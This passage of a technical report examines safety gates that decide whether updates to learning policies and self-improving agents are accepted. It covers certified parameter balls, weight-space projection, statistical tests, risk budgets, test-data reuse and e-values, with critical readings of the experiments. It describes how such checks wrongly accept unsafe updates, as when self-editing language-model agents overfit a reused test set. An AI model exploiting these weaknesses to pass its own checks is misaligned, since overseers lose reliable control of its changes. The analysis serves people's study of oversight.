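On the 4 × 4 lake, SafeAdapt preserved safety without reducing performance on the new task. In Poisoned Apple, none of the three methods produced an unsafe episode on the old task, so the certificate made a difference only in states that the policies didn't reach in the test. The certificate also protects only safety, and SafeAdapt lost as much of the policy's original reward of 1.96 on the old apple task as unrestricted retraining did.

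In a separate test, the gap in safety was wider on larger lakes. On an 8 × 8 lake, 12% of episodes on the old task were safe after retraining with EWC, compared with 100% for SafeAdapt. SafeAdapt succeeded on the new task in 88% of runs, and the other two methods succeeded in all of them. (A rate of 88% fits seven successes in eight runs better than any number of successes in ten.) The theorem guarantees that every policy in the box is safe on the old task, but not that any of them performs well on the new task.

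The guarantee covers only the old task. A SafeAdapt policy will not step into the holes of the first lake, but the proof does not rule out falls into the holes of the second while it learns. Similarly, a certified box could keep the delivery robot following the rules for the existing campus while it learned its way around a new building, but the operator would need a separate list of forbidden actions for that building.

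The proof also assumes that the robot always takes the action its policy rates highest. Learning algorithms usually try other actions at random during training, and those can be unsafe. SafeAdapt does not block such actions while the policy runs. Every listed state must also have at least one permitted action. A robot already going too fast to stop before a wall has none, so the list would have to forbid reaching that speed.

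Finally, the number of states must be finite. A program can generate the list of states from a rule such as "next to a hole, don't move towards it", so engineers don't have to write it by hand. But a robot with a camera has far too many possible images to list, and Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states to future work.

### The ball test

Scrivens proposes a simpler region, partly as a way round a limit on gates that learn to classify candidates as safe or unsafe. The test measures only how far the parameters have moved in total, as a straight-line distance from the current policy's parameters θ₀ to the candidate's θ, and accepts if

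$$\|\theta-\theta_0\|<r=\frac{m}{L}$$

Here m is the safety margin, the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle when the current policy drives a fixed set of test journeys. L is a constant such that changing the parameters by a distance x shifts no point on those journeys by more than L times x. A candidate inside the ball therefore shifts every point by less than m, so none of the journeys can reach an obstacle.

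Suppose the delivery robot never comes within half a metre of an obstacle on its test journeys, and L is 100 metres per unit of parameter change. The radius is then 0.005, so the robot can adopt any policy within that distance of the tested one without another simulation.

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tried the test on a simulated point robot that crosses a square with three round obstacles. A 240-parameter neural network controls the robot. Out of 5,000 random controllers, Scrivens picked the one with the largest margin over 100 journeys, 0.326. With L = 44.57, the radius was 0.00731.

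The system then proposed 500 random updates, each adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00033 to every parameter. The ball test accepted all 500, and none was unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation.

The ball test accepted no updates at a standard deviation of 0.01, the scale Scrivens used for rival methods. Small random changes to many parameters add up to a long step, whose typical length is the standard deviation times the square root of the number of parameters. For 240 parameters, this gives 0.01 × 15.5 = 0.155, about 21 times the ball's radius. At the smaller scale, the typical length is 0.0051, which fits inside the ball.

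About 19% of the controllers changed at the larger scale were still safe, but the ball test rejected all of them. Two other gates, which ran full simulations of each candidate, also accepted no unsafe controllers at that scale and did accept some safe ones, but they were slower than the ball test.

The 500 acceptances are also weaker evidence than they seem. If each random step of length 0.0051 had started where the last one ended, the controller would normally have left the ball by the third step, so the updates were almost certainly 500 separate variations on one controller. Because all 500 were safe, a gate that accepted every update would have scored just as well. In another run, Scrivens let the system update towards better performance inside a single ball. It moved 95% of the way to the edge and improved its score by about 3%.

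### Proved and estimated values of L

The value 44.57 for L is an estimate. Scrivens changed the controller slightly in 300 different ways, took the steepest change in behaviour, and multiplied it by 2.5 as a margin. Sampling can miss the steepest direction, and no theorem guarantees that a factor of 2.5 is large enough. If the true L is higher than 44.57, the ball is too big and the test is no longer sound.

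L can also be calculated from the controller's equations, and Scrivens presents the results as proved bounds. They are far higher than the estimates:

| Parameters | Estimated L | Proved L | Radius from the estimate | Radius from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 11.2 | 141 | 0.026 | 0.0021 |
| 2,688 | 9.1 | 1,849 | 0.035 | 0.00017 |
| 17,408 | 8.5 | 6,533 | 0.024 | 0.00003 |

The 240-parameter controller in this table is not the one with the radius of 0.00731, but their margins are similar. A typical step of 0.0051 is more than twice the proved radius of about 0.002, so the test would have rejected nearly all of the 500 updates. No single experiment at this size therefore had both a proved bound and 500 accepted updates.

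As the controllers grow, the estimated L stays about the same while the proved L rises steeply, so the ratio of proved to estimated L increases from 13 to about 770. The true L could lie anywhere between the two. For a controller with 17,408 parameters, the proved radius would let a typical random update change each parameter by only about 0.0000002. For a parameter near 1, that is close to the rounding error of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

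The guarantee covers only the journeys on the list, whichever value of L the test uses. Scrivens states this limit and compares it to the defined operating domains in aviation and automotive safety standards. A delivery address outside the list has no guarantee, even if the candidate's parameters are well inside the ball.

### What "safe" meant for the language models

Scrivens also applied the ball test to language models. L was an estimate in both cases, this time with a safety factor of 5. Language models have no direct equivalent of a path around obstacles, so each run needed its own definition of "safe".

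Scrivens measured safety for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The model's perplexity after some fine-tuning was 16.3, and any version below twice that value counted as safe. All 50 changed versions inside the ball passed, as did 92 of 100 outside it. The experiment tested whether the model stayed good at predicting text, which doesn't show whether its answers are harmful, since a model can predict text well and still give dangerous advice.

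The formula gives a radius of about 97, the margin of 16.3 divided by the estimated L of 0.168, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the vector of trainable parameters. Perplexity hardly changed anywhere within that radius.

The larger run fine-tuned 1.26 million of the 7.6 billion parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model counted as safe if it passed ten prompts designed to provoke bad answers. Scrivens reports that 158 of 200 training steps stayed within the current ball. The other 42 required testing the model on the ten prompts, and it passed every time.

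Scrivens then repeated the run with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack. The ball test accepted about the same share of steps, 151 of 200, but the model failed 20 of the 49 prompt checks and was unsafe by this definition at the end of training. A sound test preserves only the property that its user defined, and passing ten prompts was too weak a property to show much about the model's behaviour on the other 40.

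The margin is also doubtful. Scrivens set it to 1.0, apparently the share of prompts the model passed. But the final model in the 50-prompt run scored 0.98 and counted as unsafe, so a perfect score was at most 0.02 from the unsafe side. If L is in the same units, the radius should have been at least 50 times smaller. Scrivens describes the Qwen experiment as validating the mechanism, not the use of the prompts as a safety check.

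To get a proved bound at this scale, Scrivens derives a formula for L in a common type of language model when training changes only small added components. For a model with the dimensions of Qwen-7B, the formula gives a ball large enough for about two training steps. Scrivens regards calculating a usable proved bound for real models as an open problem.

### Re-verification when the region is used up

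A system that keeps improving will eventually reach the edge of its region. Scrivens's solution, *ball chaining*, is to stop there and verify the best accepted policy from scratch. The system measures that policy's margin, estimates L again and draws a new ball around it. It then needs the slow full check only once per ball, with quick distance checks in between. If the delivery robot's full simulation takes all night, the robot could adopt small updates all day and move to a new ball each morning.

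With the point robot, ten balls in succession raised the score by about 10%, compared with 3% for one ball. The margin shrank over the sequence, from 0.357 to 0.050 in one run, because better routes passed closer to the obstacles. A smaller margin makes the next ball smaller, so progress slows as the policy approaches the limit.

A simulated robot arm seemed to avoid this problem, as its margin grew from 2.88 to 5.61 over ten balls, which Scrivens calls remarkable. But the arm counted as safe if its average reward stayed above −20, so improving its reward could be expected to move it away from the limit. After Scrivens added two obstacles to the arm's workspace, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 in a representative run.

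The arm with obstacles, the harder of the two arm tasks, also produced the only false acceptances that Scrivens reports for the ball test. In one of five runs, 6 of 400 checks accepted an unsafe controller. This cannot happen with a correct L, so the estimated L was probably too low. These errors are the clearest evidence in these experiments that a test with an estimated L can fail.

### Weight-space projection

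A ball has the same radius in every direction, although some changes make a policy safer and others bring it closer to its limit. The method of Cao and Borrelli, called SCPO, takes the direction into account. It describes safety with a number g that must not be above zero, and assumes that for a change Δ in the parameters

$$g(\theta+\Delta)\;\le\; g(\theta)+\text{slope}\cdot\Delta+\frac{L}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

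Unlike in the ball test, L here limits the curvature of g, which is how fast its slope can change.

Suppose g is −0.1 and L is 2. The bound reaches zero after a step of about 0.09 in a direction where g rises with a slope of 1. In the opposite direction, g falls at first, and the bound reaches zero only after a step of about 1.09, about twelve times as far. A ball around the current policy could have a radius of only about 0.09, because it must extend equally in both directions.

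At each step, the learning algorithm proposes an update, and SCPO replaces it with the closest one that satisfies the bound. The slope is unknown, so SCPO estimates it from the values of g at recently tried parameters, with an allowance for error. It considers only combinations of those recent parameter changes, which keeps the calculation small even for a large network. If the starting policy is safe and each step preserves safety, every later policy is safe too.

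Cao and Borrelli get a safe starting policy by taking a simple controller that engineers can certify and adding a neural network whose output is initially zero. The combined policy starts out identical to the simple controller, and training gradually adds to it. SafeAdapt uses one box for all of retraining, whereas SCPO computes a new region after every update, so its policy can move much further from its starting point.

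That freedom comes with a weaker proof. SCPO first sets L to the steepest slope observed so far, which Cao and Borrelli acknowledge is optimistic. It raises L whenever an observation contradicts it, so it may correct a value that is too low only after relying on it. Calculating g for a proposed update also means evaluating a policy that may be unsafe, so SCPO needs a model or simulator of the system.

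The two experiments with SCPO are small. In the first, a network had to imitate a wavy curve that went beyond a permitted range of ±1.4. With SCPO, the network's output followed the curve and levelled off at the limit, while a penalty for exceeding the limit didn't reliably prevent violations. In the second, a controller for an object moving along a line learned from a deliberately bad teacher. The controller came closer to the teacher's behaviour but remained stable wherever the original controller was stable, including places where the teacher failed.

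Both experiments checked safety only at fixed points, using 64 points along the curve and a 50 × 50 grid of positions and speeds for the moving object. They would miss a violation between two points. A finer grid narrows the gaps, but the number of points multiplies with each added variable. With 50 values per variable, checking a robot described by six variables would take more than 15 billion points for every policy the method evaluates.

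## Rejecting too many updates and rejecting too few

An oracle that accepts only policies proved safe can err only by rejecting safe ones. An oracle that relies on trials or logged data can also accept unsafe policies, and its acceptance threshold determines how often it makes each error.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the delivery robot's operator runs 1,000 trials of a candidate whose true failure rate is 3%. The limit is 5%, so the oracle should accept it. The table shows how the outcome depends on the number of failures the oracle allows.

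| Accept at this many failures or fewer | False rejection of a candidate that truly fails in 3% | False acceptance of a candidate just over the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (Hoeffding test) | More than 99.9% | Practically never |
| 30 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 38 (exact binomial test) | 6% | 4% |
| 50 (no margin at all) | Less than 0.1% | 54% |

Two of these thresholds come from standard tests at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of √(ln 20/2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, to the measured failure rate, so a candidate passes only with 11 or fewer failures. A candidate with a true rate of 3% fails about 30 times on average, and has 11 or fewer failures in roughly one of every 19,000 tests. The exact binomial test calculates how often a policy at the 5% limit would produce as few failures as the candidate did. It allows up to 38 failures and accepts the candidate with the 3% rate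 about 94% of the time.

Both tests keep the false acceptance rate at or below 5%. The Hoeffding test's actual rate is far below that limit, because Hoeffding's inequality covers any measurements between 0 and 1, including ones that vary much more than rare failures do. The operator would have to set the permitted error δ to 75% to make this test accept at 38 failures. The actual false acceptance rate would still be about 4%, but the operator couldn't tell that from δ.

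A sharper test therefore reduces false rejections while keeping the same guarantee against false acceptances. More data can reduce both errors. A candidate whose true failure rate is 4% passes the exact test 41% of the time after 1,000 trials and more than 90% of the time after 4,000. The Hoeffding test also improves, but it needs about 5,500 trials to accept the 3% candidate as often as the exact test does with 1,000. Schweisthal and colleagues prove a similar result for their best-of-N rule, which becomes less conservative as the log grows and eventually chooses the best N available.

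### What sets the right balance

Let H be the harm from accepting a bad candidate and B the benefit lost by rejecting a good one. If the candidate is bad with probability p, accepting it is worthwhile when pH is less than (1 − p)B, which means

$$p<\frac{B}{B+H}$$

Suppose a robot makes 100,000 runs a year and its current policy fails in 4% of them. Rejecting a candidate that fails in 3% of runs leads to 1,000 avoidable failures a year, while accepting one that fails in 6% leads to 2,000 extra failures if nobody notices. Let p be the probability that the candidate is the worse one, H the harm of accepting it if it is, and B the benefit of accepting it if it is the better one. If the failures are all bumps of similar severity, H is twice B, and the operator should accept the candidate whenever p is below one third. If the bad candidate could injure people and H is 19 times B, p has to be below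 5%. Close monitoring after the update lowers H, because the operator can withdraw a bad policy after a few hundred extra bumps, but it can't undo an injury.

Both quantities depend on how safe the current policy is. On the icy paths from the earlier example, the current policy fails in 8% of runs, so rejecting the candidate that fails in 3% causes 5,000 additional failures a year, and accepting the candidate that fails in 6% *prevents* 2,000.

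The probability p also differs from the test's δ because it depends on how many of the learning algorithm's candidates satisfy the constraint. Suppose 10 candidates in 100 fail in 3% of runs and the other 90 are just over the limit. The exact test accepts about nine of the 10 good candidates and four of the 90 bad ones, so about 30% of the accepted policies break the constraint. These violations are mild, though, and a candidate that fails in 6% of runs passes only about once in 800 tests.

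### Choosing a candidate that is likely to pass

A loop can also avoid rejections by proposing policies that it can show to be safe with the available data. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) studies this for policies that treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff. For example, a job centre might offer a programme to everyone over a certain age. Each person receives one decision, so the importance weights don't multiply over a long episode.

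The simpler algorithm, CSPI, uses 20% of the data to choose a cutoff and the other 80% to test it. For each cutoff, it estimates the gain over the current policy and the probability of passing the test, then picks the cutoff with the highest product of the two. The drawback is that CSPI may pass over a larger gain that is less likely to pass. For example, it would choose a gain of 4 with an 80% chance of passing, which scores 3.2, over a gain of 10 with a 20% chance, which scores 2. CSPI also makes the test more precise by using a model of people's outcomes to remove some of the noise from the estimated gain.

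Cho and colleagues compared CSPI and CSPI-MT, an extension that tests several cutoffs, with two versions of the 2015 safety test by Thomas and colleagues, one using a t-test and one with a strict guarantee. They used two artificial datasets and data from a French experiment on job-search counselling with 33,797 unemployed people. With a permitted error of 5%, both new methods found an improvement more than twice as often as the t-test version on the artificial data, and 50% more often on the counselling data. The version with a strict guarantee never accepted any cutoff, although at least half of them were better than the current policy.

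That last result makes a strict guarantee look more restrictive than it has to be. The strict version used a Hoeffding-type bound, whereas the original 2015 algorithm used one that is tighter when variance is low. On one of the artificial datasets, the best possible gain was 0.5, and the Hoeffding-type margin would have stayed above that until the test had more than 100,000 observations, so choosing a better candidate could not have made up for the bound in a smaller test.

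To measure wrong adoptions, Cho and colleagues used a third artificial dataset, in which the current policy was already the best. Adopting the cutoff with the highest estimated gain, without a test, was wrong more than 80% of the time. CSPI, CSPI-MT and both older tests all stayed below the permitted error rate. (The paper gives the sample size as 2,000 in one place and 12,000 in another, so it's unclear how small a sample this result covers.)

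### Blending the new policy with the old one

A blend of the two policies is easier to approve because it behaves more like the policy that produced the data. In the earlier example with ten crossings, where the candidate raises the braking probability from 0.5 to 0.8, an episode's importance weight can reach 110. If the old policy makes up 90% of the blend, the braking probability is 0.53 and the largest weight is 1.8. The log is then much better evidence about the blend than about the candidate, but the robot adopts only a tenth of the change.

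In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data to determine how far to move from the old policy. Their method caps the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With a cap of 0.6, the candidate's braking probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3, which is 0.6 times the old policy's 0.5, and its probability of driving on stays at 0.2. Rescaling then raises the braking probability to 0.6. A cap of 0.4 restores the old policy, and a cap of 1.6 allows the whole change.

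The algorithm starts with the lowest cap and raises it step by step. At each step it estimates the risk from the old policy's data, adds an allowance for one unseen worst-case result, and stops before the total exceeds the user's limit. It searches upwards because picking the highest cap that looks safe would favour policies whose risk the data happen to underestimate.

For the robot, the theorem would bound the expected failure rate at 0.05 + 0.95ε, where ε measures how much the chosen cap would change if one observation were different. At ε = 0.01 this is about 6%, slightly over the 5% limit. The theorem bounds only the average over all the logs the method might receive, so an unlucky log could lead to a worse policy. The theorem also assumes exact weights, but Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

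In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial version of a molecular design problem. With no limit on the share of invalid proposals, over 80% were soon invalid. Limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Some caution can therefore speed up learning, but a 60% limit is far looser than most safety constraints.

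### Testing several candidates at once

Suppose one of five candidates for the robot has a true failure rate of 3%, the others are over the limit, and the operator can't tell which one is good. If the operator tests one at random, the chance of accepting the good candidate is about 19%. Testing all five at δ = 5% each could raise the chance of accepting at least one of the four bad ones to about 18.5%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of tests, so each candidate has to pass at 1%. The exact test then allows 34 failures and accepts the good candidate about 80% of the time.

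Testing all five candidates takes 5,000 trials, although a single log of old data could be used to test them all. If the operator already knows which candidate is good, correcting for multiple tests needlessly lowers that candidate's chance of passing from 94% to 80%.

CSPI-MT makes a smaller correction for multiple tests by accounting for overlap between candidates. For example, policies with age cutoffs of 40 and 41 treat almost the same people, so their test results nearly always agree and need less correction than those of two unrelated policies. The algorithm starts with the cutoff most likely to pass, then adds cutoffs with larger estimated gains as long as the whole group is expected to pass. It helped most on the artificial dataset where many people didn't respond to treatment and choosing a single cutoff was unreliable.

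The same approach becomes harder with thousands of candidates. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) considered 2,949 policies for deciding which customers of a technology company should receive text messages. A new policy had to keep at least as many customers and raise messaging costs by no more than 50%. SNPL adds random noise when shortlisting policies, so that no single customer's data can affect the selection much. This lets it test the shortlist on the same data, with a modest correction, instead of setting some data aside.

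With 12,000 observations and a strict guarantee, SNPL found an acceptable new policy in 99.3% of simulations, compared with 34% for the best alternative, and never wrongly adopted a policy. But on artificial data with clearer differences between policies, SNPL found an improvement only about 20% of the time, compared with 54% to 63% for the Bonferroni correction, because the added noise hid differences that a simpler test could detect.

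*Diverse exploration*, an earlier method, deploys every candidate that passes the test. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) noticed in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* that data from one policy give precise estimates for similar candidates and poor estimates for the rest. Similar candidates therefore pass more easily, and the loop can get stuck among them. Their algorithm trains one candidate on all the training data and the others on random resamples of it, tests them all on separate data, and divides the next batch of episodes equally among those that pass.

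A grid-world experiment with 40 episodes per round compared diverse exploration with a version that proposed and used only one policy at a time. Over 50 runs, diverse exploration confirmed an optimal policy after 16 rounds on average and succeeded in every run. The single-policy version took 22 rounds and failed in five runs. On two standard control tasks, a car in a valley and a swinging two-part pendulum, diverse exploration increased total reward by only 3% to 5%. The candidates in these two tasks were blends that kept 90% of the old policy, and blends that kept less of it needed many more rounds.

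Cohen and colleagues report that wrong acceptances were "well below" the permitted 5%. Their correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of accepted policies that are bad, which is weaker than limiting the chance of accepting any bad policy. The required reward was also lenient because it was a lower bound on the average reward of all the policies used so far, including the early ones. A candidate could therefore be worse than the current policy and still count as safe.

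### Changing behaviour only where the evidence is clear

SPIBB copies the old policy wherever the log has too few examples. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that users typically set the threshold for "too few" by hand.

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, use disagreement between good policies instead. Their method finds the policy with the best estimated result and collects the others that the data can't clearly distinguish from it. Where one of these disagrees with the best policy, the method can *abstain*, leaving the decision to the old policy. If all the good candidates brake earlier at crossings but only some cut through the courtyard, the new policy could brake earlier and still go round the courtyard.

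A small bonus for each abstention controls how cautious the new policy is. The method tries five bonuses from 0 to 0.2, tests the resulting policies on separate data, and returns the first one that passes. With five tests, the Bonferroni correction widens the margin by about 41%, so the test needs twice as much data to restore the original margin. The new policy also keeps whatever mistakes the old one makes in the doubtful cases.

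Sawarni and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two possible treatments per person. Wrong adoptions stayed within the permitted 5%. With 1,000 or more observations, abstention found an improvement more often than either version of the 2015 test, and more often than a test of only the policy with the best estimated result. With 500 or fewer, abstention missed more improvements than that single-policy test.

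### Strict checks and pressure to loosen them

The argument for strict checks is that unchecked updates are often bad. The error rate above 80% in the CSPI-MT experiment comes from a deliberately unfavourable case, where every possible change made the policy worse. But in the best-of-N experiments, choosing the highest estimate usually did harm with a real language model. Approximate tests can also fail badly. In the text-message study, one method used 75% of the data to choose a policy and the rest to test it. Its permitted error was 10%, but with 500 observations or fewer, up to 44% of the policies it adopted broke a constraint.

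The opposing argument is that if a check blocks most improvements, the operator will keep running trials without seeing a benefit and eventually loosen the threshold or bypass the check. This may be worse than a moderate check that people keep using. There is good evidence that strict tests can block nearly everything. In the CSPI-MT experiments, the Hoeffding-type test missed every improvement. Researchers do loosen their tests in response. Cho and colleagues chose guarantees that hold only for large samples because the strict ones were too conservative, and the SPIBB benchmark ran its t-test at only 10% confidence. But none of these experiments included an operator who could override the check, so they don't measure how often that happens in practice.

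Even when there is real pressure to accept more updates, lowering the confidence level is a poor first response. In the robot example, replacing the Hoeffding test with the exact one raises the acceptance rate of the 3% candidate from almost 0% to 94% and keeps false acceptance below 5%. Dropping the margin would add only 6 more percentage points, but it would raise the chance of accepting a candidate just over the limit from 4% to 54%.

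## Errors that build up over many updates

A loop that runs for months makes hundreds of accept-or-reject decisions, so errors that are rare in a single check become likely overall. Suppose the delivery robot's learning algorithm proposes 100 candidates that all fail slightly more often than the 5% limit allows, and each independent check has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting its candidate. The probability that all 100 checks correctly reject is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the robot has about a 99.4% chance of adopting at least one policy that breaks the limit. On average, it adopts five.

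This is a pessimistic case, because most learning algorithms also propose some good candidates and some that are easy to reject. But a run of borderline candidates is plausible, because an algorithm that maximizes reward under a limit tends to move towards that limit. The point robot's routes, for example, passed closer and closer to the obstacles.

### Risk budgets

The simplest remedy is to set a *risk budget*, a limit on the probability of any false acceptance over the whole sequence, and give each check a share of it. Equal shares amount to the Bonferroni correction again, now applied across updates, and the limit holds whether or not the checks are independent. If 100 checks share a 5% budget equally, each can have at most a 0.05% chance of a false acceptance.

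Dividing δ by 100 moderately increases the number of trials needed. With Hoeffding's inequality, this number grows with ln(1/δ), so in the robot example it rises from about 3,745 to 9,502. The exact binomial test could still use 1,000 trials, but it would allow 28 failures instead of 38, and a candidate with a true failure rate of 3% would pass only about 40% of the time instead of 94%. Restoring the 94% pass rate would take roughly 2,300 trials.

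Equal shares only work if the operator knows in advance how many checks there will be. For an open-ended run, the shares can shrink with each check. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives one schedule, which allots δ/(k(k+1)) to check number k. The shares are a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on of the budget δ, and they never total more than δ however long the run lasts. With this schedule, the Hoeffding bound requires about 4,600 trials for the first check, 15,300 for the hundredth and 21,000 for the thousandth.

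Rejections also use up part of the error budget, since any check could have ended in a false acceptance. Wu and colleagues reserve each share of the budget before looking at the data and keep a permanent record, so that restarting the program doesn't reset the count. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) likewise counts every change to a software agent against a fixed error budget.

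### Reused test data

An error budget is only as reliable as the error probability claimed for each check, which assumes that the test data did not influence the choice of candidate. Running new trials for every candidate satisfies this assumption. Reusing a fixed log or set of simulated journeys violates it after the first check, because the result gives the learning algorithm information about those particular journeys. Later candidates build on the ones that passed and gradually overfit the test data.

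The most common acceptance rule for self-improving language-model agents makes this worse because it has no margin. In every round, it keeps any change that raises the score on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this "greedy" rule on three small language models that edited their own instructions, scoring every edit on the same 40 questions. In one set of runs, the models' answers varied randomly and there was no large improvement to find, yet the models still adopted 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 new questions, 72% to 100% of those edits brought no improvement.

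Many of the useless edits were harmless. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy over the run, but the largest lost none, even though all of its adopted edits counted as false. The experiment had only three runs per model and doesn't separate the effect of reusing the questions from the effect of the random answers.

A bigger test set only postpones the problem. If the learning algorithm sees only "accept" or "reject", there are 2ᵏ possible sequences of verdicts after k checks, and each could lead to a different next candidate. To cover them all over 100 checks, the operator has to divide the 5% among about 2¹⁰⁰ candidates instead of 100. The robot would then need a reusable set of about 90,400 journeys. That is fewer than the 950,200 needed for 100 separate sets of 9,502, but the requirement now grows in proportion to the number of checks. If the algorithm sees exact scores,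 it learns more from each check, and the set has to be even larger.

### Small losses that add up

If the acceptance rule tolerates small losses, the policy can get steadily worse even without any statistical errors. Such rules are attractive because testing for "not much worse" needs less data than testing for "better". Suppose the robot's operator accepts any candidate whose failure rate is at most 0.2 percentage points above the current policy's. Starting from 4%, correct decisions under this rule can raise the failure rate to 5% after five updates and 8% after twenty.

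Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this drift in 2021 under the name *bio-creep*. They considered predictive medical software whose manufacturer keeps submitting modified versions for approval. According to Wu and colleagues, the three compared approval policies by how many bad and good modifications each approved, and one of their guarantees limits the probability of ever approving a bad one. They also found that a policy becomes less able to approve good modifications as it uses up its allowance for error.

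The losses can't accumulate if each candidate must also stay within 0.2 points of a fixed reference, the *original* policy. An absolute limit such as the robot's 5% has the same effect, although the robot can still drift from well below the limit to just below it.

### Scrivens's theorem for learned gates

Shrinking error allowances make a check stricter over time, so a loop may end up rejecting nearly everything. Scrivens proves that this must happen to a gate that predicts whether an update is safe from its measured features, when the features of safe and unsafe updates overlap. The theorem concerns the two conditions from the start of the report, finite total risk and unlimited accepted improvements.

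Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe update at step n, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts a safe one. The theorem rests on the bound

$$\mathrm{TPR}_n\;\le\;C\,\delta_n^{\beta},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

where C and β depend on how much the two kinds of update overlap.

The bound above depends on the ratio of a feature value's frequency among safe updates to its frequency among unsafe ones. If this ratio never exceeded 50, a gate that accepted 0.1% of the unsafe updates could accept at most 5% of the safe ones. Usually the ratio has no maximum, which is why the exponent β is below 1, but very high values are rare. Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, then gives the bound.

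If the error allowance shrinks as c/n², the bound on TPRₙ shrinks as 1/n^(2β). When the overlap condition holds for a β above one half, these bounds have a finite sum over infinitely many steps, so the gate accepts only a finite expected number of good updates and learning eventually stops. The same argument works for any allowance that shrinks as a power of n greater than 1.

For a run of N checks, Scrivens also calculates the most that such a gate can achieve. Suppose the classifier's score follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of update, and the average score of safe updates is Δ standard deviations higher. The best gate accepts every update above some threshold. With a total budget B, an equal share for each check is best, and the expected number of acceptances, if every update offered were safe, is

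$$U^*=N\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N)+\Delta\big)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Take N = 100, B = 1 and Δ = 1. Each check may accept 1% of unsafe updates, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. Adding 1 gives −1.33, and Φ(−1.33) is 0.0924. The gate can accept at most 9.24 of 100 safe updates. At a million checks the ceiling is only about 87.

B = 1 is also a loose budget, since it allows one false acceptance on average if every update is unsafe. With B = 0.05, the ceiling for 100 checks drops to 1.1.

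### Classifiers tested over 500 steps

Scrivens tried three learned gates on the simulated point robot with 240 parameters, for 500 proposed updates each.

| Gate | Unsafe updates accepted | Safe updates accepted | Sum of false acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained once, on 200 labelled examples | 37% | 42% | 183.6 |
| Same network, retrained every 50 steps | 3% | 1% | 13.5 |
| Safety-margin rule with an adaptive boundary | 9% | 5% | 45.2 |

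None of the gates met both conditions. The first had a persistently high error rate, and the second rejected every update after step 42. In further tests, standard classifiers also failed, including a deep network that labelled all 1,000 of its training examples correctly but then accepted many unsafe updates.

These results support the theorem less than they appear to. Two of the three gates accepted unsafe updates more often than safe ones, and the first accepted safe updates only slightly more often. About 81% of random changes to this controller are unsafe, and with the first gate's error rates, about 79% of accepted changes would be unsafe. Such gates would be useless even for a single update, whether or not errors accumulate.

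The standard classifiers also ran with fixed thresholds, so they were bound to fail the first condition. If a gate has a constant error rate, even one error in a billion checks, its total risk grows without limit over an endless run. An experiment to test the theorem would have to tighten the threshold over time and measure how fast the acceptance rate for good updates falls.

### More evidence per candidate

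The theorem and the ceiling both assume that the separation between safe and unsafe updates stays within a fixed limit. This is reasonable for a classifier that sees only a controller's parameters, which are a poor guide to how it will behave. On three simulated bodies, Scrivens measured separations of only 0.06 to 0.09. But an oracle that runs the candidate can collect as much evidence as the operator allows.

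In 1,000 trials, a robot policy with a 3% failure rate fails about 30 times and one with a 5% rate about 50 times, a difference of roughly three standard deviations. With Δ = 3, the formula's ceiling for 100 checks rises from 9.24 to about 75 at B = 1, and from 1.1 to about 39 at B = 0.05. The exact binomial test passed a similar share of the good candidates, 40%, at B = 0.05. Quadrupling the number of trials doubles Δ to about 6 and raises the ceiling to almost 100.

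More evidence also removes the endless-run limit. If the operator supplies the growing number of trials that the shrinking schedule requires, the total risk stays within 5% and a candidate with a 3% failure rate keeps about the same chance of passing at each check. Both of Scrivens's conditions then hold, provided that such candidates keep appearing. Wu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own version of the limit, which applies if there is a fixed ceiling on how strongly the evidence from one check can favour a candidate. They note that the limit can stop applying to a loop when the evidence is increased.

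Scrivens also concedes that the best classifier may satisfy both conditions if the error allowance shrinks more slowly than any such power but still has a finite sum, as 1/(n ln² n) does. The finite-run ceiling still applies, so progress would be very slow.

The warning still holds for gates that judge updates by appearance, with the same amount of evidence each time. It doesn't establish Scrivens's broader recommendation to build safety gates on verification instead of classification. The headline comparison, 87 accepted updates against 500,000 for the ball test, assumes updates small enough for the ball test to accept half of them. Both papers are single-author preprints. Readers can recompute the ceiling themselves, and Scrivens acknowledges that the single-step bound is a standard inequality, so readers have to take less on trust in the mathematics than in the experiments.

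### E-values: evidence as a bet

Gathering enough evidence takes fewer trials if the operator can stop as soon as there is enough. An ordinary test doesn't allow this, because someone who checks the result after every trial and stops the first time it is favourable will accept bad candidates more often than the stated 5%. *E-values* avoid the problem by treating the test as a betting game.

For the robot, the game can start with one unit of imaginary money. Each successful trial multiplies it by 0.97/0.95, or about 1.021, and each failure multiplies it by 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. If the candidate's true failure rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

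$$0.95\times\frac{0.97}{0.95}+0.05\times\frac{0.03}{0.05}=1$$

so the money doesn't grow on average, and with a higher failure rate it shrinks. The amount after any number of trials is an e-value. A result called Ville's inequality says that money in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20 units. The operator can therefore look after every trial and accept as soon as the total reaches 20, with a false acceptance probability of at most 5%.

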